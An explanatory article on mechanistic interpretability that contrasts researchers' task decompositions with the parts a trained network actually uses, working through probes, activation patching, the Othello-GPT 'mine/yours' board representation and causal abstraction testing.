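# When researchers' task decomposition differs from the model's internal decomposition

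## How researchers divide a task and look for its parts inside a model

A neural network is a computer program that people train rather than write. Its designers choose the architecture, the data and the training procedure, and training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good. Nobody specifies how the finished network gets from an input to an output. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to find out by examining what the network computes internally.

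Researchers usually start from the task. To answer the question "In what year was the author of *Middlemarch* born?", a person would first recall the author, George Eliot, and then her year of birth, 1819. The author is an intermediate variable, a quantity used to get from the question to the answer. A researcher who expects a language model to follow the same steps will look for a place inside it where "George Eliot" is represented between the title and the date. A task decomposition is a researcher's division of a task into steps, variables or concepts, like the one in this example. The internal decomposition is the division into parts, if there is one, that the trained network uses to compute its output. If the title often appeared next to the date in the training data, the model could connect them directly, without representing the author in between, and the two decompositions would differ.

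The researchers' decomposition and the model's can also differ in the concepts they use. Interpretability researchers call the set of concepts and distinctions that a person or model uses to represent a subject an ontology, a term borrowed from philosophy. A model might take as many steps as the researchers expected and still use categories that none of them had thought of.

### The pieces of a language model

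Most of these models are transformers, the design behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes this list, called the residual stream, as the place every layer reads from and writes to. Because the layers' contributions are added together, a late layer can read what an early layer wrote.

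Inside a layer, attention heads move information between tokens. In "Mary sat down because she was tired", a head processing "she" can fetch information from the stream at "Mary". The rest of the layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), handles one token at a time and consists of neurons. In the simplest design, a neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. Weights are numbers learned in training, and they stay the same from one input to the next. Activations are the numbers the network produces while processing a particular input.

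Anyone can point to a neuron or an attention head, because engineers built the network out of them. Concepts are another matter. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls neurons and heads "architectural coordinates" and describes features, the field's usual word for a model's internal concepts, as "hypotheses about variables used by the model". The most common hypothesis of this sort is that a concept corresponds to a direction, a fixed pattern across many activations. If $a$ is the list of activations at some point in the network and $v$ is the pattern, the strength of the concept is

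$$v \cdot a = v_1a_1 + v_2a_2 + \dots + v_da_d$$

Reading a single neuron is the special case in which $v$ has only one nonzero entry. If the hypothesis is right, adding a multiple of $v$ to $a$ should make the model behave as though the concept were more strongly present.

This works often enough that much of the field relies on it, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives refusal as an example. Researchers have found a direction that pushes a model towards or away from refusing requests, but the model may also represent refusal in other ways, including curved shapes that no single direction captures. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list four assumptions that interpretability research often leaves unstated: that concepts are represented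 as directions, that concepts and mechanisms sit in particular components, that each matters on only a small fraction of inputs, and that complicated computations arise from simpler modules. They want a mathematical theory that would establish when each assumption holds and when it fails.

### Information a model holds and information it uses

A probe is a small classifier that reads a labelled property from a model's activations. To build one that identifies a book's author, a researcher runs the model on many questions about books, records the activations at one layer, trains the classifier to name the author from those activations alone, and tests it on new questions. If the classifier does well, the information is present at that layer. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) asked whether the model uses the information a probe finds, which early work had largely assumed. A probe's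 accuracy can't answer this because it shows only a correlation.

A probe can find information that a network does not use to compute its output. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) constructed a small network where this is true by design. Suppose, for illustration, that a network adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and that a few of its neurons hold $x + y$, but every weight leading out of those neurons is zero. A probe can read $x + y$ from those neurons perfectly, even though the network would give the same answers without them.

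A probe may also compute a property that the network doesn't. If a layer holds $x$ and $y$ in separate neurons, a probe for $x + y$ can succeed by adding them, even if the network never does. A probe may also memorise its training labels, which researchers check for with a control task that uses random labels. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites an experiment by Voita and Titov in which a probe scored 97.5 on the real task and 91.9 on the control. Accuracy hardly distinguished the real property from random labels, but a measure of how much effort the probe needed differed almost sixfold between the two tasks.

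To find out what a model uses, researchers intervene by changing its activations or weights and observing how the output changes. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues erased properties such as part of speech. They trained a linear probe to read a property, removed the directions the probe relied on, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated the process. Then they compared the model's drop in performance with the drop from removing the same number of random directions. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the property mattered to the task. Other interventions replace activations instead of erasing a property from them. The interchange intervention, for example, uses activations from a second input.

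In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), the philosopher Timo Freiesleben says that part of a model represents a concept only if it becomes active when the concept is present, and if removing or altering it changes how the concept affects the model's predictions. Many well-known findings meet only the first condition. In one image classifier, Bau and colleagues matched as many as 37 units to the concept "airplane". When researchers in a follow-up study switched off units of this kind, accuracy on the relevant class fell by only about 8% on average, with one extreme case of 50%. Freiesleben takes this as evidence that the units do not represent the concepts.

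If intervening on a part of the model changes the output in the predicted way, that is fairly good evidence that the model uses that part. An intervention that changes nothing is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use it. If many units share a job, losing some of them may have little effect, and networks are also known for a "hydra effect", in which other components make up for a missing one.

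### Three kinds of mismatch

Researchers sometimes assume that a model has a part it lacks. For example, a customer who pays for a £3.70 sandwich with a £5 note might assume that the shopkeeper subtracts £3.70 from £5, when the shopkeeper actually counts up from £3.70, putting down 10p to make £3.80, 20p to make £4 and £1 to make £5. The change is right, but the shopkeeper never calculated the figure £1.30, so a search for that figure in the shopkeeper's thinking would fail or, worse, seem to succeed.

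In other cases, the model distinguishes between things that the researcher treats as one. Similarly, a shopper just writes "potatoes" on a list, but a cook separates waxy potatoes, which hold together in a salad, from floury ones, which fall apart.

Researchers and the model can also divide the same material along different lines. A librarian shelves books by subject, while a removal firm packs them by size. Neither scheme is finer than the other, because each box holds several subjects and each subject is spread across several boxes. The best-known neural network example is Othello-GPT, a model trained on the board game Othello. Researchers had looked for discs represented as black and white, but the model represented them as "mine" and "yours".

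A missed distinction is harder to notice than an assumed part that does not exist, which should eventually show up as a failed intervention. A probe learns from labels, and the labels come from the researcher's own categories. A probe for "potato" would work well on the cook without revealing any finer distinctions the cook makes. Freiesleben makes the same criticism of a well-known technique for testing whether an image classifier relies on a given concept. The technique needs examples of the concept, so it cannot find concepts that people do not have.

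Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts. In Freiesleben's example, a network must tell sweaters from shoes. It could use overall shape, or cues that people also use, such as pleats and laces. It could also use a texture typical of sweaters, which is reliable but which people ignore, or background colours that happen to differ between the two sets of photographs. All of these lower the training error, so nothing in the task itself favours the human choice. Freiesleben speculates that the useful concepts people do not use outnumber the ones they do. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, whether or not anyone can name it, and note that most research has focused on concepts that people can name.

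### Why correct outputs leave the question open

Many procedures can compute the same function, so a model that always answers correctly may not be doing the task the way people do it. A shopkeeper, for example, can count up from the price or subtract it from the amount paid. Both methods give the same change for every price, so correct change doesn't show which one the shopkeeper used.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that networks trained on the same examples can learn different algorithms for the same task. The networks were small enough to analyse in detail, and the task was modular addition, which wraps around as hours do, so that on a twelve-hour dial 9 + 5 = 2. Some networks learned what the researchers call the Clock algorithm, which places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the two angles. Others learned the Pizza algorithm, which takes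 the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle and finds the sum from the line that runs from the centre through that midpoint. Small changes to the training settings or the random starting weights could change which algorithm a network learned, and some networks ran several procedures in parallel.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) examines small networks that draw an image by taking each pixel's coordinates and returning its colour. Two of them draw the same symmetrical skull. The symmetry is visible in the internal representations of one network, while the other, trained conventionally, produces the two sides of the face through separate and entangled pathways. This difference can't be detected from their outputs.

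Larger comparisons give weaker evidence that networks can compute the same function in different ways than the modular addition result does. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) followed 20 pairs of networks with different training histories through a long stretch of shared training. In 16 pairs, the two networks reached matching accuracy, but their internal representations still differed measurably. However, they disagreed on about 3% of individual predictions, so they were not computing exactly the same function.

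Behaviour still helps researchers narrow down which algorithm a model uses. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that researchers have been too quick to set behavioural studies aside, since errors and odd cases can indicate a particular algorithm. The Pizza algorithm, for example, should be more error-prone when two numbers sit almost opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint falls close to the centre, where the line is hard to read. Internal activity alone rarely reveals the algorithm either, according to *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), so some researchers recommend measuring both behaviour and internal activity.

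### Neurons that respond to several things

Neurons are the obvious place to look for a network's parts. Early work on image classifiers found some that each seemed to represent one thing, and others, called polysemantic neurons, that respond to inputs people would consider unrelated. A well-known example responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Superposition is a hypothesis about why this happens. A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ perpendicular directions, but for many more that are nearly perpendicular. If only a few concepts are present in any one input, a network could give each concept its own direction and store more concepts than it has neurons, with only slight interference between them. Each neuron would then help represent many concepts, so the inputs that activate it would look arbitrary.

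Polysemantic neurons alone do not show that a model uses superposition. The blog post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three other ways they can arise, the simplest of which needs only two neurons. If one concept lies along the direction $(1, 1)$ and another along $(1, -1)$, each neuron's activation depends on both concepts, even though the directions are perpendicular and there are no more concepts than neurons.

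In October 2026 Cammarata, who had helped to find the early examples, turned against the superposition hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The paper's working hypothesis is that the field, Cammarata included, misread those examples, and that most neurons have one main job or a few related ones. Christopher Potts, one of Geiger's co-authors, called this little more than a hunch, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). If superposition is right, researchers have to separate the features mixed together in a network's neurons before they can interpret it, but if it is wrong, this step may introduce divisions that the network never had.

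Researchers have responded to these problems with five views on how to find the parts. The first is to write down a candidate algorithm, as Geiger and colleagues do, and test by intervention whether the network contains its variables. The second is to use another algorithm to learn the parts from the activations, as a sparse autoencoder does, or from the weights. Cammarata holds that the neurons are already the parts. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition, and would judge each proposal by what it helps researchers predict and change. The fifth view is that the difficulty lies in language, because the model's concepts may be there to find but people need words for them, perhaps new ones.

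People who hold these views disagree about whether models take the steps that a task seems to need, and whether the labels safety researchers use, such as "deceptive" or "harmful", match distinctions inside models. They also disagree about whether differences between the researchers' decomposition and the model's hinder people who try to oversee a model by looking inside it. Evidence can help answer all three questions.

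## Othello-GPT: a board recorded as mine and yours

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the mover's colour, and the trapped discs are then turned over. One move can flip discs on the far side of the board, so someone with only a list of moves must work out each disc's current colour.

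In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on lists of this kind. Othello-GPT has eight layers, a residual stream of 512 numbers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. It learned to predict the next move from 20 million games of random legal play. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. Memorised games can't explain this, because when Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games, its error rate was still only 0.02%.

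### Probes for black, white and empty

A person would find the legal moves by working out the board first, so Li and colleagues looked for the board inside the model. They trained probes to label each square black, white or empty. A linear probe, which scores each label with a weighted sum of the activations, was at most 79.6% accurate at any layer. A nonlinear probe, a small two-layer network, reached 98.3%. The same kind of probe reached only about 75% on an untrained copy of the model, so the nonlinear probe was not just computing the board from the moves.

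Li and colleagues tested whether the model used this information. They chose a square, adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe's output showed a different disc there, and let the model finish its computation. They counted as errors any legal moves missing from the model's top predictions and any illegal moves among them, judging legality by the edited board. The model averaged 2.68 errors without the intervention and 0.12 with it. The intervention worked even for positions that no legal game could reach, where average errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. They concluded that the model represents the board, and that the representation is "nonlinear in an essential way".

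That was awkward for researchers who expected models to represent concepts as directions, because this simple model had a well-defined concept and apparently no direction for it. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda recalls that Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, had predicted that the nonlinear probe was doing a computation on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, thought the representation itself was nonlinear.

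### The same board with different labels

Nanda got the clue from single neurons, some of which fired on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 when one player was to move, and to the opposite colours when the other was. This pattern is the same on every turn if discs are labelled "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours" (belonging to the opponent) rather than black or white. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and any move that is legal for black would be legal for white if every disc on the board changed colour. A model that records ownership can therefore use the same computation on every turn.

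In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg retrained linear probes with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty". The table gives the probes' accuracies in per cent at successive points in the network.

| Point in the network | Colour, linear probe | Colour, nonlinear probe | Ownership, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 90.9 |
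| 1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 5 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 6 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 7 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

The ownership column is probably shifted by one layer relative to the other two. Point 0 should be the start of the network, before any attention head has moved information between tokens. In the same paper, a probe at that point distinguishes empty squares from full ones only 76.8% of the time. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own copy of the model and got almost the same figures for ownership, but theirs start at the end of layer 1. If the ownership column is moved down one place to correct for this, the linear probe for ownership is still more accurate than the nonlinear probe for colour at every layer.

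The interventions also became simpler. To turn one of "your" discs into one of "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at every layer. This reduced average errors from 2.723 to 0.10. The older method reached about the same level, 0.12, but needed several rounds of optimisation. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

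The interventions based on colour had worked nearly as well, even though their labels did not match the model's. When black is about to move, turning a black disc white also turns one of "my" discs into one of "yours", so at any given moment the two edits are the same. Successful interventions therefore did not reveal the mismatch. Someone discovered it only by trying other labels and finding that a much simpler probe was enough.

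### Why a linear probe cannot recover colour

Suppose the model records two values, each along its own direction. Ownership, $o$, is $+1$ if a disc belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Turn, $t$, is $+1$ if black is about to move and $-1$ if white is. The disc's colour, with $+1$ for black and $-1$ for white, is then the product $o \times t$.

| About to move | Disc belongs to | $o$ | $t$ | Colour $= o \times t$ |
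|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | mover | +1 | +1 | +1 (black) |
| Black | opponent | −1 | +1 | −1 (white) |
| White | mover | +1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
| White | opponent | −1 | −1 | +1 (black) |

A linear readout computes a score $\alpha o + \beta t + \gamma$, with fixed numbers $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and answers "black" if the score is positive and "white" if it is negative. To get both black cases right it needs

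$$\alpha + \beta + \gamma > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad -\alpha - \beta + \gamma > 0.$$

Adding these gives $2\gamma > 0$. To get both white cases right it needs

$$-\alpha + \beta + \gamma < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \alpha - \beta + \gamma < 0,$$

and adding these gives $2\gamma < 0$. No number $\gamma$ is both positive and negative, so no linear readout of ownership and turn gets all four cases right.

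A nonlinear probe, however, can compute the colour from $o$ and $t$. Their sum is $2$ or $-2$ for a black disc and $0$ for a white one, so $|o + t| - 1$ gives the colour exactly, and two hidden neurons are enough to compute an absolute value. Nanda suspected that the original nonlinear probe had learned something like this. If so, the probe was calculating colour from two quantities the model represented, as Olah had predicted.

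The argument assumes that the model has no separate direction for the product of ownership and turn. If it had one, a linear probe would have found it. Nanda also trained separate linear probes on black's turns and on white's. When the turn is fixed, colour equals ownership or its negative, so a linear probe should work. Both were nearly perfect on the middle part of the game, and their directions were almost exact opposites, as the formula predicts.

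The plateau near 75% also makes sense. A game starts with four discs and gains one with each move, so on average about 47% of squares are empty. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed black or white at random for the rest would score $47 + 53/2$, or about 73%.

Nanda and colleagues raise a general philosophical worry, which they call "projecting our preconceptions". Newton's law of gravity, for example, uses the square of the distance between two objects. If a model of physics had a neuron for that square, the neuron would represent distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly, and researchers would have to choose which description to use.

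In Othello-GPT, though, attention heads and neurons also support the case for ownership, beyond the simplicity of the probe. Some attention heads attend only to moves by the player about to move, and others only to the opponent's. In the model trained by Hazineh and colleagues, nearly all the heads in layers 3 and 4 did one or the other. The labels also help to explain neurons. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, predicted each neuron's activation with a short series of questions about which squares were mine, yours or empty, which move came last and which discs it had turned over. This worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. When they switched off the neurons for one pattern that makes a move legal, predictions worsened about five to ten times as much along that pattern as along a comparable one. The effect was incomplete,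 so other mechanisms must also contribute.

### Flipped discs and late-game shortcuts

A programmer would probably track the board one move at a time, updating the previous position by placing the new disc and flipping the trapped ones. A transformer would need roughly one layer per move to do this over a whole game. Othello-GPT has eight layers, so it has to work out each position from the full list of moves in a few steps.

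Nanda and colleagues nonetheless found a direction for each square that marks whether the latest move flipped the disc there. A linear probe for "flipped" reached an F1 score of 97 out of 100, a measure that accounts for both missed flips and false alarms. When they subtracted the direction for a flipped square and compared the model's predictions with the board without that flip, errors fell from 1.686 to 0.486. The direction therefore affects the output, although less cleanly than the ownership directions do. A record of changes is odd in a network that can't update a board move by move. They present it as a hint about how the model computes the board, but don't explain it.

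They also checked the order of the steps. If the model works out the board and then the legal moves, the board should be complete at an earlier layer than the moves. For each position, they compared the earliest layer at which the probes got all 64 squares right with the earliest layer at which the legal moves were right. They read the moves by applying the model's final output step to the intermediate activations. In the first half of the game, the expected order mostly held. From about move 30, the model often had the legal moves before the full board, and this became more common as the game went on.

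Because the model may not need all 64 squares, Nanda and colleagues repeated the check with 90% of the board, and again with only the squares that make each legal move possible. The moves still often came first. They suggest the model has a shortcut for the endgame. Few squares are empty by then, and an empty square is increasingly likely to be a legal move, so a rule such as "empty and next to certain discs" may be good enough.

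The model's record of the board still matters late in the game. When Nanda and colleagues edited it after move 30, errors fell from 1.988 to 0.112. Hazineh and colleagues found that their interventions became weaker as the game went on, and suspected that the model falls back on surface statistics. The results are compatible because Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time, while Nanda and colleagues edited all of them. If the model has more than one route to the answer, an edit at one layer may miss some of them. The researchers' decomposition, in which the model works out the board and then the moves, therefore describes the early game fairly well but is incomplete for the late game.

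*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that the probability the model gives to illegal moves rises as the board fills, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

### How much of the accuracy comes from flips

A probe could score well without finding anything interesting. Someone who noted which player placed each disc, and ignored every flip, would still get much of the board right. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a way to allow for this. The floor is the accuracy that simple inputs, chosen in advance, already make possible. The ceiling is the best accuracy possible from the full input, and the headroom is the gap between them. The normalised score is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

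$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

In Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. For the floor, Garg used a record of whether anyone had played on each square, which player did, and how many moves ago. With linear methods throughout, this gives a floor of 0.803 for mine/yours/empty, and the probe on the model's activations scores 0.986. So

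$$U = \frac{0.986 - 0.803}{1 - 0.803} = \frac{0.183}{0.197} \approx 0.93.$$

The mine/yours probe recovers about 93% of what disc placement leaves unexplained, which is the effect of flips. The black/white/empty probe scores 0.745, below its floor of 0.762, so the share it recovers is about −0.07.

Garg also measured how much the activations improve a probe that already has the placement record. Adding them changed accuracy by −0.001 for colour and raised it by 0.180 for ownership. A linear colour probe that is right three times in four could therefore get its whole score from information about who placed each disc, so its accuracy is not necessarily evidence that the model tracks colour.

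The result for colour depends on the choice of floor. If the simple inputs are only the move number and the square's position, the linear colour probe recovers 33% of the headroom instead of none. The ownership probe's result hardly changes: it recovers 96% of the headroom above that lower floor and 92% above the highest one Garg tested. Inputs that roughly predicted the flips would raise the floor further. The method measures only what a probe can read, so the evidence that the model uses the board still comes from the interventions. Garg ran the same check on published probes for places, truth and users' attributes, and some of them scored barely above the floor.

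### Other copies of the board, and structure across squares

Othello-GPT could hold a second representation of the board besides the one already found. Singh and colleagues tested for this at the end of layer 5, where their probes were 99.4% accurate. They removed the two directions that each square's probe relied on and trained new probes on what remained. The new probes were 33% accurate, which they describe as random. They conclude that the representation is unique.

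That is good evidence against a second linear copy at that layer, especially since Elazar and colleagues had to repeat this kind of removal many times to erase parts of speech from language models. It doesn't rule out a nonlinear copy, which the new linear probes could not have detected. The 33% is the score for guessing among three equally common labels, which is a little strange because a probe that always answered "empty" would be right about 47% of the time over a whole game. Perhaps the figure gives each label equal weight, or perhaps the new probes trained badly.

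The new labels corrected one assumption and left another in place, which is that each square is a separate concept. Three labels for each of 64 squares make 192 directions, all learned independently. In May 2026, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether a smaller set of parts could generate them. Their probe learns a list of numbers $r_s$ for each square $s$ and a list $f_c$ for each label $c$. It also learns how to turn the model's activations into a grid of numbers $B$, which records what is on each square of the current board. The score for label $c$ on square $s$ is

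$$r_s^{\top} B f_c.$$

With 52 numbers per square and two per label, this probe reached 99% accuracy with about 58% as many parameters as the independent probes. A standard compression of the independent probes to the same size reached only 85%, so the probe's accuracy at this size comes from representing squares and labels separately. The probe was not given the board's layout, but about 60% of the squares with the most similar lists of numbers were neighbours on the board. Edits through this probe changed the model's moves as intended, with errors close to zero.

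Lee and colleagues do not claim that the model itself stores the board in this form. It might store 192 separate facts, or it might combine squares and owners by a common rule. The probes and interventions fit either description, because the paper's factors reproduce nearly the same 192 directions. The relabelling showed that "mine" and "yours" describe the model's board representation better than "black" and "white", but it did not show what the smallest parts of that representation are.

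### Why a game is an easy case

The evidence that Othello-GPT records the board by ownership is about as strong as interpretability evidence gets. Hazineh and colleagues found the same pattern in their own model, so the result doesn't depend on one training run. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports accurate linear probes for mine, yours and empty even in models that learned several versions of Othello with different rules, although the probes were less accurate than in models trained on a single game. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) covers seven families of larger models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and in some cases recovers the board layout with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples.

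The result depends on the model's size and training data. Hazineh and colleagues trained a one-layer model that made legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe could read most of its board, but editing the board did not change its moves as expected, so the model seems to hold information that it doesn't use. Li and colleagues trained a model on about 112,000 real championship games. It made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time, and even nonlinear probes read its board with at most 90.6% accuracy. Cao and colleagues cite work by Vafa and colleagues showing that this model can accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board, which means its predictions don't depend on the board alone.

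Othello also made the mistake unusually easy to find and fix. A short program can compute the true board after every move, so researchers had unlimited correct labels and could convert them from colour to ownership by swapping black and white on alternate turns. They also had good reason to expect the model to represent the board, because they knew the board was enough to determine the legal moves. Nanda estimates that the board takes up 128 of the 512 dimensions in the residual stream, a large share that makes sense for a network trained on only one task. Language has no comparable source of correct labels, and Nanda warns that a language model has far more to represent and less room for each thing. Nanda got the main result in about 20 hours, but only after getting the idea for which labels to try from studying a neuron. Someone studying a language model's idea of honesty, say, would not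 know which labels to swap, or whether a swap would be enough.

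## Proposing the parts and testing them by intervention

Researchers first described Othello-GPT's board in the wrong terms, but their interventions still worked. Despite the risk of such errors, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Causal Abstraction* for guessing at a model's parts, as long as an experiment can show the guess to be wrong.

Geiger, Christopher Potts, Thomas Icard and their co-authors start from the fact that researchers already have a complete low-level explanation of any neural network. The weights and the arithmetic account for every output, but they don't help anyone understand the network. For many tasks, people can also write down a short algorithm in concepts they do understand, but they need to know whether it describes the network or is only a "just-so" story. Geiger and colleagues compare this problem to studying the mind, except that researchers can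 measure and adjust every number in a neural network, which nobody can do with every cell in a brain. Claims about a network's structure can therefore meet "the highest standard of rigorous falsification through experimentation".

To be tested this way, a task decomposition must be a causal model, which is a set of variables with rules for computing some of them from others. In the birth-year example, the variables are the title, the author and the year. One rule gives the author of each title, and the other gives each author's year of birth. These rules predict the ordinary answers. They also predict what happens if someone changes a variable partway through, and a network can give the right year for every book but fail this second test. For example, if someone changes the author to Charlotte Brontë, the answer should become 1816, even though the question still mentions *Middlemarch*.

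### Swapping activations between inputs

To run the test, a researcher needs an alignment map, a function that says which part of the network's activations corresponds to which variable, and which activations stand for which value. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under that map if

$$\tau(N_i(x)) = A_{\tau(i)}(\tau(x))$$

for every input $x$ and every intervention $i$ that the map covers. $N$ is the network, $A$ is the algorithm and $\tau$ is the translation that the map provides. On the left, the researcher changes the network's activations, lets it finish and translates the result into the algorithm's terms. On the right, the researcher translates first and makes the corresponding change in the algorithm. Both routes must lead to the same place.

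An arbitrary change to the activations may not represent any author, so researchers take the new values from the network itself. In an interchange intervention, also called activation patching, they run the network on a "source" input and record the activations of the part they are interested in. Then they run it on a "base" input, replace that part's activations with the recorded ones, and let the network finish. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, give the example of copying activations from "The capital of France is" into a run on "The capital of Germany is". If the model then answers "Paris", those activations matter to the answer. Researchers who are testing a specific algorithm can also predict the result of every swap, including the swaps that should change nothing.

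The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{swaps where the two outputs agree}}{\text{all swaps tried}}$$

### An example with three books

Suppose two small networks give the author's year of birth for *Middlemarch* and *Silas Marner*, both by George Eliot (1819), and for *Jane Eyre*, by Charlotte Brontë (1816). Each network has three title neurons, one per book, and two author neurons, which the title neurons switch on. The first network computes the year from the author neurons. The second computes it directly from the title neurons, and its author neurons don't affect the output. Both networks always answer correctly, and a probe could decode the author from either.

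The table shows what happens when a researcher copies the author neurons from the source run into the base run.

| Base | Source | Algorithm predicts | Author-first network | Direct network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Middlemarch* | *Silas Marner* | 1819 | 1819 | 1819 |
| *Middlemarch* | *Jane Eyre* | 1816 | 1816 | 1819 |
| *Jane Eyre* | *Middlemarch* | 1819 | 1819 | 1816 |

Only swaps between books by different authors distinguish the networks. Of the nine possible swaps, counting those between a book and itself, five keep the same author, so the direct network scores 5/9, or about 56%, without using its author neurons. In their 2021 work on networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, Geiger and colleagues counted only swaps that should change the answer. By that count, the author-first network scores four out of four and the direct network scores zero.

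The researcher could still wrongly conclude that the direct network's title neurons hold the author, because copying all three from another run gives the predicted year every time. Copying just one shows the difference. If the *Middlemarch* neuron in a *Middlemarch* run takes its value from a *Silas Marner* run, all three title neurons are off and the direct network has nothing to compute a year from. In the first network, the author neurons have the same values for both Eliot books, so copying one or both between those runs changes nothing.

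Even the author-first network's perfect score doesn't show that its "author" neurons represent the author. Each author has a different birth year, so the neurons could just as well represent 1819 and 1816. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) makes the general point that the score compares only outputs, not the algorithm's variables or the links between them. Asking a second question, such as where the author was born, would help, because intervening on neurons that represent the author should change both answers.

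### Variables spread over many neurons

The example gave every variable its own neurons, which real networks may not do. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that answers "yes" only if two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are both 1. It has two neurons,

$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2\sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ,$$

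and answers "yes" if $h_1 + h_2$ is more than 1.8. Suppose a researcher thinks that $h_1$ holds the first input. Copying it from the input $(1, 1)$ into a run on $(0, 1)$ should turn "no" into "yes". But the copied $h_1$ is 0.60 and the original $h_2$ is 0.94, which add up to only 1.54, so the answer is still "no".

The researcher's algorithm is correct, but the network stores its variables along different axes from the ones the researcher chose. Rotating the pair $(h_1, h_2)$ back by 20 degrees recovers $x_1$ and $x_2$ exactly. If the researcher applies this rotation in both runs, copies the first coordinate from one run to the other and then undoes the rotation, the network answers "yes" as predicted.

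Distributed alignment search learns the rotation, since nobody could guess the right one for thousands of neurons. It starts with a random rotation, makes many swaps in the rotated coordinates, and compares each output with the algorithm's prediction. It then adjusts the rotation to bring the outputs closer to the predictions, while the network's weights stay fixed.

The search fits the map to the hypothesis, so a flexible enough map could make a false hypothesis look true. Geiger and colleagues checked for this by running the search on untrained networks. It achieved nothing in small networks, but scores rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, because a large random network contains some useful structure by accident. Restricting the map to rotations limits the problem. Sutter and colleagues proved that an unrestricted map can make almost any algorithm fit.

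### Comparing rival algorithms

A good score is stronger evidence for an algorithm if other plausible algorithms score badly. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a small network on a task that psychologists use to study reasoning about relations. The network takes two pairs of objects and outputs "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. For example, the answer is "yes" for $(A, A, B, B)$ and $(A, B, C, D)$, and "no" for $(A, B, C, C)$.

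They compared three algorithms that all solve the task. The first works out whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. The second stores only the result for the left pair, and the third stores only the identity of the first object. In a network with 16 neurons per layer, the best first-layer scores were 1.00, 0.90 and 0.52, where chance is about 0.5. These scores come from the best of three attempts and were measured on the same swaps used to learn the rotation, so they slightly overstate how well the method works, but the gap between the first and third algorithms is still large. With a search that could only assign variables to groups of neurons, the first algorithm scored 0.60, and researchers would have rejected it.

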